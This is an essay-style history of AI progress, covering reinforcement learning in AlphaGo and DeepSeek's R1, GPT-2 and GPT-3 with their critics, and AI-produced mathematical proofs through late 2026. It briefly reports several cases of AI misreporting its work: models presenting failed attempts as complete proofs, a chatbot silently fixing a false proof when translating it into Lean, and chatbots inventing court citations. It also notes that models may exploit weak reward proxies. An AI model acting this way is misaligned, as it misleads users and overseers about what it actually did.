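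DeepMind presumably gained money, staff and confidence from AlphaGo, and these may have mattered a great deal to AlphaFold. AlphaFold's success shows that the laboratory could do more than games, but it provides very little evidence about whether AlphaGo's way of learning works outside games.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A much better test came from language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a language model to reason, with a model called R1. Its first experiment, R1-Zero, worked as follows:

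1. Give a language model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical answer or a programming task with tests.
2. Let the model write a group of solutions, each with its reasoning.
3. Reward each solution for a correct final answer, and also for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Nobody grades the reasoning itself.
4. Compare each reward with the group's average. Make every word of the better solutions slightly more likely, and every word of the worse ones slightly less likely.

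If 4 of 16 solutions are right, and a right answer gets 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. DeepSeek's method subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, which is 0.43 here, so each right solution gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing about the answer from that problem.

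DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model solved 15.6% of the problems before this training and 71.0% after. When the trained model tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it solved 86.7%. The finished R1, which also learned from selected written examples, solved 79.8% on the first attempt.

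This method has no opponent, so self-play was not essential either. The method is close to the second stage of AlphaGo's training in 2016, in which a network that had learned from people improved by being rewarded for the final result. In 2018, Irpan had named this order of training as one way reinforcement learning might become more useful.

The first stage matters because a model that never finds a right answer gets no useful reward. If it solves a problem on one attempt in a thousand, a group of 16 attempts has only about a 1.6% chance of containing a success, compared with 97% if it solves the problem on one attempt in five. This partly explains why nine years passed between AlphaGo and R1. Language models first had to become good enough at mathematics and programming to sometimes succeed by luck.

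AlphaGo's tree search, however, did not carry over. DeepSeek tried it and reported that it failed, partly because a sentence can continue in far more ways than a game of Go. An episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with Eric Jang, who has rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, explains what is lost without it. AlphaGo Zero's search suggested a better move at every turn, so the network could learn from each one. A language model may write 100,000 word fragments and then learn only whether the final answer was right, not which fragments helped. In 2026 MIT Technology Review was promoting an article which argued that current AI still did not use the machinery behind AlphaGo's win. That is a reasonable description of R1 as far as tree search is concerned, but it overlooks the reinforcement learning, which had carried over.

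### Where the objection held

Nobody has made this approach work without a reliable way to judge the result. A computer can check a number or run a program, but it can't easily check whether a business plan is sound or an essay is worth reading. A model trained on a poor substitute for such a judgement may learn to exploit the substitute. Lee Sedol made a similar distinction on the tenth anniversary of his match, saying in Segye Ilbo's *이세돌 "알파고, AI 시대 미리 보여준 사건"* that AI is overwhelmingly strong where the rules are clear, as in Go, and that people must still set the standards and make the final judgement.

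The StarCraft and Dota systems also had little direct use. Neither became a product, and OpenAI retired its Dota program, OpenAI Five, in 2019. They were more useful indirectly. OpenAI used the same software to train a robot hand, and later used the same learning algorithm to train language models to follow instructions, with rewards based on people's ratings.

Quick, plentiful practice has been the hardest feature of games to replace. A real robot, for example, cannot practise a million times overnight, and it breaks things. *The Trouble With Reinforcement Learning* observes that many algorithms work very well in simulation but struggle on physical machines. Engineers have partly solved this for walking by training the controller in simulation while randomly varying friction, weight and other conditions, so that the real robot is just one more variation. Handling objects is harder to simulate.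 Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind introduced in March 2025, learned its physical skills largely from people operating robots by remote control.

In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported a robot model that first imitated people and then improved through its own practice and human corrections. On some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the extra training more than doubled the amount of work it completed in a given time. AlphaGo's training had followed the same order, but this practice took place on real robots in real time, and people had to step in when the robots went wrong.

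## GPT-2 and GPT-3: language models described as mere imitation

The language model that DeepSeek rewarded for right answers had first learned by repeatedly guessing the next word in a huge amount of text. OpenAI showed how much a program could learn this way with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Few people denied that these models wrote fluently, but critics objected that they imitated language without understanding it. Some also named particular things that such models would never do. Several of those predictions failed within a few years, but critics still raise the objection about understanding.

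### Why predicting words might teach more than word order

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. During training, its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Training then uses backpropagation to adjust the weights and reduce the average loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

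A model can reduce its loss a good deal by learning spelling, grammar and which words tend to occur together. To reduce it further, it may have to learn other things. One page in GPT-2's training data gave the French sentence "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", followed by "I'm not a fool" in brackets. A model that can translate French can predict those English words much more easily. Similarly, arithmetic helps to predict the end of a sum, and knowledge of geography helps to predict the answers in a quiz.

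In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues made this argument more formally. If a text contains a task, an input and the right output, a perfect predictor of the text must also predict the output perfectly. The lowest possible loss on the text is therefore also the lowest possible loss on the task. This holds only for a perfect predictor, and a real network might reach a fairly low loss through shortcuts. In early experiments in what they called a "toy-ish setup", large models did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than from labelled examples.

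Some of the best evidence that prediction can teach a model more than word order comes from an experiment with the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the game, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to suit the new position. The result refutes the claim that a program trained to predict sequences can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. It doesn't prove that a model trained on English contains a similar picture of the world, because Othello has firm rules and only 64 squares.

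### GPT-2's modest results

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the model's reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering "rudimentary". OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it feared misuse.

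"Rudimentary" was a fair description of GPT-2's abilities. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") to the end of a news article and let GPT-2 continue. The summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and they confused details such as how many cars had crashed. But without the "TL;DR:" the score fell by almost a third, so the model had learned what the phrase was for. Its translations into French were slightly worse than word-for-word substitution from a dictionary. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and its wrong answers included naming California as the largest American state, to which it assigned a fairly high probability.

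GPT-2 did better at reading comprehension, where it matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the 127,000 training examples they had learned from. Even there, it often answered a "who" question with any name in the text. Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2's performance without special training was "far from use-able" in practice. But larger versions did better on nearly everything, which was encouraging.

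### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much better. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable values and found that, with enough data and training, the loss on new text closely followed a simple formula:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*<sub>c</sub>/*N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

*N* is the number of adjustable values, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens, and *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant of about 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>. For a model with 1.5 billion such values, the formula gives a loss of (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>/1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>0.076</sup>, or about 2.30. A model ten times larger should have a loss 10<sup>−0.076</sup> = 0.84 times as large, or about 1.93. These losses mean that the smaller model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 10%, and the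 larger one about 14.5%.

Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. But the curve showed no sign of flattening within the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, and similar formulas held for the amount of data and computation. They expected the formulas to fail eventually, perhaps in models with around a trillion adjustable values, but thought this estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

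The scaling law partly answered Papert's complaint that nobody could say how networks would perform at realistic sizes, but it was a curve fitted to measurements, not the theory he wanted. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical explanation for it, so they could not easily tell when to trust it. The law predicts only the average loss, and they warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

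"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using ten times as much computing power to train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this was wrong and that model size and data should grow about equally. Their 70-billion-parameter model, trained on far more text, beat an earlier DeepMind model four times its size.

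### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights (the values adjusted during training), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe giving it tasks without further training. They wrote solved examples, typically between 10 and 100, into the prompt (the text the model continues), followed by an unsolved one. For instance, several English sentences with French translations might come before an English sentence on its own. The weights stayed the same, so the same network could both translate and do arithmetic.

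| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, with examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63% | 86% | 68% |
| Questions about a text (CoQA, word overlap with the right answer) | 55 | 85 | 91 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4% | 30% | 45% |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas) | 71% | 89% | 90% |
| English to French (BLEU, similarity to a human translation) | 5 | 33 | 46 |

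Most of the earlier records belonged to systems that researchers had trained specifically for each test, and the system with the record for factual questions could also look up documents. The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is slightly uneven because the prompts differed and GPT-3's training data included more French.

The LAMBADA result in the first row countered an objection to making language models larger. Another group had noticed that doubling the size of a language model had recently added only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, and had concluded that enormous increases in hardware and data were "not the path forward". Within months, GPT-3 beat the record by 18 points. Much of this gain came from the examples in the prompt, which showed the model that the answer had to be a single word, but GPT-3 still beat the record by eight points without them.

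GPT-3 also had striking weaknesses. It did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It did badly on school English examinations, and it could almost never restore a word whose letters had been reversed. The last failure is less surprising given that the model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

Arithmetic was the clearest case of a sudden change. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of two-digit additions right, and GPT-3 got all of them right. GPT-3 also got 80% of three-digit additions right, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model could not simply have memorised the answers. It often failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was doing some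 sort of calculation, though not reliably.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) before GPT-3 appeared. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a person could intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression then means working out the intention behind it, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on text alone cannot learn their meanings.

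They illustrate this with two people on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without seeing the things they talk about. It then cuts the cable and pretends to be one of them. The octopus manages small talk well enough. But when a bear attacks the person at the other end, who has only sticks and asks how to use them for defence, the octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

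Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2 and got useless replies. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no model trained only on text could do so. GPT-3 disproved the claim about arithmetic within months by adding two-digit numbers.

Later chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, but this is weaker evidence against the argument. The octopus had overheard only two people's conversations, while a chatbot's training data presumably includes plenty of advice for campers. An octopus that had read that advice could repeat it without knowing what a bear was, so a good answer cannot show that Bender and Koller were wrong about meaning.

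A harder test uses sentences that nobody has written before. Bender discusses a famous pair in which the police denied the protesters a permit because they "feared" violence, or because they "advocated" it. A translator into French has to know who "they" are to choose the right pronoun. She accepts that surface patterns in text can often supply the answer, but says that the general case requires understanding. The original Winograd schemas are all built like this pair. GPT-3 got 89% of them right, but only 78% of a harder set on which people score 94%. It is unclear what score would make surface patterns a poor explanation.

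The argument also applies less clearly to newer systems. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning from text linked to other data, such as pictures, and many later chatbots have trained on pictures too.

### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". The phrase "stochastic parrot" became much better known than the rest of the paper, which was mostly about harm. They warned that huge training sets would be impossible to document and would reproduce the prejudices of the internet, and that training on them would use a great deal of energy. They also warned that people would mistake fluent text for something somebody meant.

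Good evidence already supported the last warning. Brown and colleagues had asked about 80 Americans to judge whether short news articles came from a person or from GPT-3. The participants were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Chatbots still make things up, and the companies that build them still reveal little about their training data.

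The parrot is less accurate as a description of what the models can do. A parrot repeats what it has heard, while GPT-3 could use words that its testers had just made up. Told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote about getting one from an uncle and loving to play it at home. It did less well with "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something. It wrote about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went outside and ate ice cream. The grammar is fine, but the sentence suggests a quarrel more than a sword fight. The four authors could reply that recombining patterns in new ways is exactly what they meant by "stochastic".

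### Marcus and Davis's failed prompts

Gary Marcus, who had also criticised AlphaGo, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on everyday reasoning and published the results in August 2020. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. In another prompt, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half. In a third, a lawyer's suit is stained, and in GPT-3's continuation the lawyer goes to court in a bathing suit.

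Marcus and Davis had chosen prompts they thought might cause trouble, and they posted all 157 they tried. By their own count, GPT-3 got about as many right as wrong. They concluded that nobody could trust what it wrote. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that a single bad continuation doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. GPT-3 picks at random among likely continuations, and many stories about mysterious drinks end in death. When he changed the prompts or sampled several continuations, he got sensible answers to many of the same problems. Marcus and Davis had anticipated this. They thought that getting the right answer with some wordings was little use if the user can't tell in advance which ones will work.

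By 2022 a newer version of GPT-3 correctly answered several of the published prompts that the original had failed, and later models made such mistakes much less often. Those prompts were on the internet by then and could have been in the training data, which weakens the evidence of improvement, but newer models also do far better on new questions of the same sort. Although the failures described GPT-3 well, they were a poor guide to its successors. The complaint about reliability has held up better, because a system that is right 99% of the time is still hard to use unsupervised if nobody can predict which answers will be wrong.

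### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks and later led AI research at Meta, thinks that predicting text cannot lead to human-level intelligence because most of what people know about the world was never written down. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he gave the example that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought that no text explained this, so even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering what would happen to the object.

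He has also argued that errors must accumulate. If each token has a chance *e* of taking an answer irretrievably off course, the chance that *n* tokens all stay on course is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, only 37% of 1,000-token answers would be right. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to errors that a model can't recover from. Reasoning models such as o1, which do better with more time to reason, often notice a mistake and go back.

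His argument about data is stronger. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times the amount of text used to train the largest language models. The comparison is rough, because much of what a child sees is repetitive and text is very condensed. Still, children learn to clear a table without millions of attempts, which robots can't yet do. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to work on an alternative.

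His general claim will be hard to settle even if someone builds a system as intelligent as a person. Developers now train models with pictures, people's ratings and rewards for correct answers as well as text, so he could say that predicting text alone had not achieved it.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

These critics were prominent but few. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language, to find out what the field as a whole thought. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then predicted what share of their colleagues would agree. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

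Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and the results cover only those 327.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
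| Tests using only text can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |

The first row shows the survey's largest misjudgement. Respondents thought nearly half of their colleagues believed in scaling, when only about one in six did. The enthusiasts may have been louder, or their papers may have attracted more attention. Respondents knew they were almost evenly divided on whether a model could understand language.

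The sample was about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. It included too many Americans and too few people from Asia, and many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. The statement about scaling was also extreme, so someone could reject it and still expect larger models to be very useful. In a strict sense the majority may have been right, since today's chatbots depend on techniques that came after GPT-3 as well as on size.

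But other answers from the survey now look less accurate. About half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require grammatical structures from linguistic theory, and about as many thought they would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. The most successful language systems since then have used little of either. These answers surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of 2022 already borrowed very little from linguistics.

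The survey also shows why it is difficult to measure how long recognition took. Most researchers had not accepted the case for scale by 2022, but nearly everyone in the field was discussing large language models and many were using them, which an observer could easily have mistaken for acceptance. Work on such models came to dominate the field soon after ChatGPT was released that November, about four years after GPT-2.

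### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by six researchers at Apple, started a similar dispute about reasoning models. It tested models on puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

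On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, though they had room to write more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Marcus called the paper a possible knockout blow for language models.

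The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came from Alex Lawsen, who listed an AI model as his co-author. He pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, in which people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving them. He also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions would not fit in the space allowed, and that models did well when he asked for a short program that would print the moves. Lawsen later said that he had begun the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but his point about the river puzzle was correct.

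Compounding errors also explain part of the sudden collapse. One wrong move ruins a Hanoi solution, so LeCun's formula fits this case much better than it fits ordinary reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, regardless of the number of disks, and never corrects a mistake will solve 7 disks 88% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. This does not explain why the models stopped early or why the procedure didn't help them.

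A Spanish team repeated the experiments a month later, and its results partly supported both sides. The models easily solved very large river puzzles when the team used only ones that had solutions. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved 20 disks, over a million moves, without an error. An ordinary computer program split the task into single moves, gave the language model the strategy, and had it answer each step several times until one answer was clearly ahead. This shows that language models can take part in very long chains of reasoning without going wrong, but not that a model can organise such a chain by itself. The Apple team had claimed only that models could not do so on their own.

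### The critics' position in 2026

By 2026 language models were producing claims of new mathematical results, far beyond the sums that GPT-2 couldn't do. Bender still holds that chatbots only manipulate the form of language. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in 2022 that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u", she took the tweet as an attempt to defuse a description that was bad for his company.

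She also attributes reports that models can reason to the people testing them, who in her view interpret a series of likely next words as reasoning. Claims about a model's capabilities generalise from a limited set of benchmarks, and she considers them unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its results. She wants much more severe testing before anyone uses such systems.

Critics were right to ask for severe tests, and this has been more productive than the argument about meaning. Marcus and Davis's prompts and the Apple puzzles exposed weaknesses that other researchers could check and look for in newer models. Critics also want a theory of how language models work, as Papert did for earlier networks, and nobody has supplied one in either case. The lack of a theory is a reason for caution about these systems, but it is weak evidence about what the next one will be able to do.

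## Mathematics by language models: from contest problems to research claims

In the spring of 2025, the best language models could match top human entrants in school mathematics contests where the answer was a number. Mathematicians mostly want proofs, which show why a statement must be true, and critics had good evidence that the models could not write them. By December 2026, models had produced machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures, and mathematicians were arguing about whether anyone understood the proofs. Some of the largest claims have not yet been fully checked.

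### Low marks, then gold medals

The USA Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems and requires a full proof of each. In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave that year's problems to several language models within hours of the problems' release, and later added newer models, bringing the total to eleven. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experienced olympiad competitors marked each solution out of 7.

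The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 attempts at individual problems earned full marks.

In many solutions, the models tested a pattern on small numbers and then asserted it for all numbers. This often works in a contest that asks only for an answer, but it is not a proof. For example, *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but at 40 it equals 41 × 41. One model correctly found that every even number solved a problem, but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed training that rewards a single final answer. The models almost always presented their attempts as complete proofs, whereas people usually know when they have failed to solve a problem.

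Petrov and colleagues concluded that language models were far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning. The scores supported this conclusion, but it was out of date within four months. In July 2025 DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The olympiad's markers graded DeepMind's entry, and former medallists graded OpenAI's.

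### Why contest problems were not enough

An olympiad problem always has a solution, and a talented teenager can find it in an hour or two with a fairly small set of techniques. Students practise those techniques on thousands of old problems, and a language model can train on all of those problems. In research, nobody knows in advance whether a conjecture is true or whether existing techniques can settle it. Critics could therefore object that success at olympiads didn't show an ability to do research, because the models might have learned only the tricks that work in contests.

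Harder tests removed some of these advantages. Tier 4, the hardest section of the FrontierMath benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, began with 50 research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the section saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and the later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems. But the errors can explain only part of so large a rise.

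A correct answer on FrontierMath does not show that the reasoning was correct. The First Proof project therefore asked for proofs, using problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research without publishing the solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that expert referees passed at least one AI solution for 7 of the 10 problems in First Proof's second round. However, each problem was already known to have a short proof.

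### The Erdős problems: a false start

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, ranging from curiosities to famous conjectures. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the solutions, and Weil deleted his post.

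The sceptics were right about what GPT-5 had done, and some also drew wider conclusions. The columnist Parmy Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, saw the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was becoming less clear. But the blunder, like GPT-3's mistakes, was a poor guide to what later models could do. The search was useful too, because mathematicians often lose track of old results. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped to reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved since that October, mostly by searching the literature.

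Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake at Christmas when they posted an AI proof of problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that by 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof, and Barreto used another AI tool to confirm the new proof's logic.

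### From obscure problems to a famous one

Many of the first new solutions were minor. Bloom, who had criticised the use of his list as a benchmark, says many of the problems were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. The announced totals could also be misleading. In May 2026 a DeepMind team announced that its system had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine were formal statements drawn from seven problems, and that the system had unambiguously resolved only four of those.

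The result on the unit distance problem was much harder to dismiss. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, and most mathematicians believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics.

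Nine leading mathematicians published comments on the proof's correctness and importance, along with a simpler version of it. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Other mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which is good evidence against the brute-force objection in this case.

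### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Mathematicians could read the unit distance proof, but models were soon producing proofs too long or too numerous to check by hand. Researchers turned to Lean, a programming language for proofs. An author writes a theorem in Lean and supplies the steps, each of which must follow from the axioms or from something already proved. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if one does not follow, so a proof that passes is as trustworthy from an unreliable model as from anyone else.

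The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a leading Lean expert, proposed four questions for such proofs, which Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*:

1. Does the formal statement match the question that people were asking?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement? An author could cheat by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or by adding the conclusion as an axiom.
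4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can deal with the last three questions almost completely, but the first needs a person, and the result can depend on it. Erdős problem 741, for example, mentions the density of a set, which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share doesn't approach a single value as more numbers are counted, so mathematicians distinguish exact, upper and lower density. Erdős's wording can legitimately be read as meaning any of the three. DeepMind's system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the question is still open for lower density.

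### A test with a fixed budget

The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce their successes and not their failures, a weakness shared by lists of vindicated toys. The announcements also often leave out what the attempts cost, how much people helped, and how much of the solution was already in print.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test to answer most of these complaints. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures whose resolution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

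With more attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of more than $220,000, Astra resolved five of the 68. One was the first problem on Bloom's list. It dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest still open. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Doubling produces one such set, 1, 2, 4, 8, but 3, 5, 6, 7 also works and its largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The fraction is 8/16 in the first set and 7/16 in the second, and the best general construction had reached about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be arbitrarily small, so the answer is no.

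Two out of 68 is a low score, but specialists had tried and failed to solve these problems. The score may understate the models' ability, because a model could find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. At $300 an attempt, each resolution cost roughly $10,000.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up" by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a model had proved that blow-up can happen, and released a written proof and a Lean version.

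The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had the model attempt all six unsolved Millennium problems. As many as 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. The proof covers a fluid pushed by an outside force, which Clay's rules allow. Three days later, Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled" but promised an unhurried review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

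It is unclear how independent the result was. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for almost a year and had kept drafts in an OpenAI programming tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on them. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of the work before its release, and that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence through training.

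The Lean proof also turned out not to match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, explain how this can happen with a small example. The expression *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1). They gave a chatbot a false proof of this claim, based on the wrong factors (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof, from which a reader could learn nothing about the submitted argument.

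In OpenAI's case, one estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters most to people trying to learn from the written proof, because the Lean certificate does not cover it.

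On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

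In late November only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release marked a new era.

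### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no proof in ordinary prose. The next day the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they used several independent checkers, so a bug in any one of them would be a poor reason to doubt the result. The formal statement also matched the one already in the library.

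The main claims had the following status in early December 2026:

| Claim | Machine check | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Lean proof released | Experts believe it; Clay's review continues |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | Three withdrawn, 14 revised; many unreviewed |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, half of another Millennium problem (OpenAI, October) | Lean proof released | Five physicists approved the formal statement but do not claim to understand the proof fully |
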